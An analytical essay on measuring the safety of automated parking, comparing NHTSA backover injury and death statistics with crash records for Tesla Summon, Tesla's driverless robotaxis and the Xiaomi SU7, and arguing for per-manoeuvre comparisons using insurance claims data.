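The US has required rear cameras on new passenger cars since May 2018, so injuries from reversing should have fallen as newer cars replaced older ones. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2023) estimates that, off the road, reversing vehicles injured 14,736 people outside a vehicle in 2016 and 7,157 in 2021, a drop of 51%.

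But injuries from vehicles moving forwards, which a rear camera can't prevent, fell by 45% over the same period. On that comparison, cameras explain little of the decline in reversing injuries. From 2017, reversing injuries fell by 46% and forward ones by 26%, which suggests cameras had a larger effect. The estimated effect depends on the starting year, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of data.

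Deaths from reversing vehicles did not fall. NHTSA's *Fatality and Injury Statistics in Non-Traffic Crashes, 2012 to 2014* (2016) reports an average of 226 a year, compared with 263 in 2017 to 2021. Each figure is based on few records, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that cameras should have brought.

Comparing the same model with and without a rear camera is a better way to measure the camera's effect than using national totals. The totals can't isolate that effect because they mix old and new cars and don't include how often people reverse. Insurers are well placed to make the comparison because they know how many cars they cover, what equipment many of them have, and what each claim cost. The same method could measure the effect of automatic rear braking, which should help more than a camera because it still works when the driver is looking elsewhere.

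The result would also set a fairer standard for Summon. NHTSA's figures cover vehicles of all ages, including many without a rear camera. A new Tesla has one whether its owner summons it or reverses it herself, so the average American driver is too easy a benchmark.

### Low speed and low risk

Developers often argue that parking systems are safe because the cars move slowly, and for property damage the argument is sound. Robotaxis that backed into objects at 1 or 2 mph, and most summoned cars that hit bollards, probably needed little more than bodywork repairs. A car that nudges a standing adult at that speed will usually frighten them more than hurt them.

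The argument fails for anyone who can't get out of the way. Impact force depends heavily on speed, but crushing force does not. A two-tonne car puts about 500 kg on each wheel, whether it is moving at 1 km/h or 100 km/h. If it can climb a 17% slope, as the German valet-parking protocol requires, it can also push on level ground with a force equal to the weight of about 330 kg. It can keep pushing on a person pinned against a wall until something stops it.

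A toddler behind a reversing car can be run over and killed even at low speed, so driving more slowly helps only if it gives the car or its user time to notice the child. Reversing cars kill children most often in driveways, where they seldom move fast. Private driveways, which may be quiet and free of traffic, are among the places where Tesla recommends using Summon.

It is unclear whether an automated car is better or worse than a human driver at avoiding a child while backing up. Many backovers happen because the driver can't see the child, and good rear sensors could cover that blind spot. But a driver may know that she left her two-year-old playing outside, and the car's software doesn't have that information.

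Sources disagree about whether the Cybercab has already injured somebody at parking speed. Loynds says a 5 mph crash in Austin caused a minor injury that involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board, and that none of the four driverless Cybercabs was going much above 8 km/h (5 mph). The Austin crash is weak evidence either way until someone reconciles these accounts.

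### Comparing like with like

The records differ in what gets into them and in how much use lies behind them.

| Record | How a crash enters it | Count | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart valet parking | No public count found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tesla Summon | Complaint to Tesla or NHTSA | 97 crashes | "Millions" of sessions |
| Xiaomi SU7 | Complaint to Xiaomi | 255 complaints | 30,931 recalled cars |
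| Tesla's driverless robotaxis | Company's report to NHTSA | 24 crashes | Nearly 2 million miles |
| US drivers reversing off the road | Police and death records, scaled up | 263 deaths and 10,076 injuries a year | Unknown |

Crash rates per mile are misleading when comparing Summon with robotaxis. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had one reported crash about every 80,000 miles. If Summon made two million trips averaging 50 m, as assumed earlier, it had one about every 640 miles, which makes it look more than 100 times as dangerous. But the robotaxis covered most of their miles on roads, away from obstacles such as bollards, while a car using Summon is close to something it could hit for nearly the whole trip.

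A rate per manoeuvre is much fairer, because a driver and an automated system both have to get the same car out of the same space. No agency counts parking manoeuvres, but the number can be roughly estimated. If Americans use 200 million cars and reverse each of them twice a day off public roads, they make 146 billion manoeuvres a year. With 10,076 injuries, human drivers would injure one person in about 14 million manoeuvres and kill one in about 555 million.

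At that rate, we would expect two million Summon sessions to cause 0.14 injuries. Ten million would cause 0.7 on average, with about a 50% chance of none. Summon's record of no reported injuries is therefore what we would expect if it were exactly as safe as a human driver, but the same record would be unsurprising if Summon were several times more dangerous. Tesla would need roughly 43 million sessions without an injury to show that Summon is at least as safe as a human driver.

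A Summon trip also includes driving forwards through the car park. Adding the people hit by forward-moving vehicles more than doubles the human injury rate and cuts the number of sessions needed to about 19 million. This favours Summon too much, because some of those people were hit on private roads, not in car parks. A comparison of deaths would need about 1.7 billion sessions. Summon will not reach that number for years, so the case that it prevents deaths has to rest on tests and engineering.

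Scrapes are common enough to compare much sooner, but only if they are counted in the same way for human drivers and automated systems. To take an invented figure, suppose an insurer receives one parking claim for every 50,000 manoeuvres by human drivers. Summon, with one reported crash in 20,600 sessions, would look 2.4 times worse. However, the two rates count different things, because people make a claim when a repair costs more than their excess, and they complain to Tesla or NHTSA when they are annoyed enough and think the car was at fault.

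Comparing complaints with claims can't show whether Summon or a human driver crashes more often, because the answer depends on what share of each one's crashes is reported. If one in ten Summon crashes led to a complaint and one in three human scrapes led to a claim, Summon would be about eight times worse than a human driver. If those shares were reversed, it would be slightly better.

Using insurance claims for both sides of the comparison avoids this problem, as long as the insurer knows whether anybody was driving. It could then compare parking claims per manoeuvre between owners who use Summon and owners of the same model who don't. Owners choose when to use the feature and may avoid busy or awkward places, so the insurer would also have to compare similar car parks. Calculating a useful rate requires combining insurers' claims data with Tesla's session counts.
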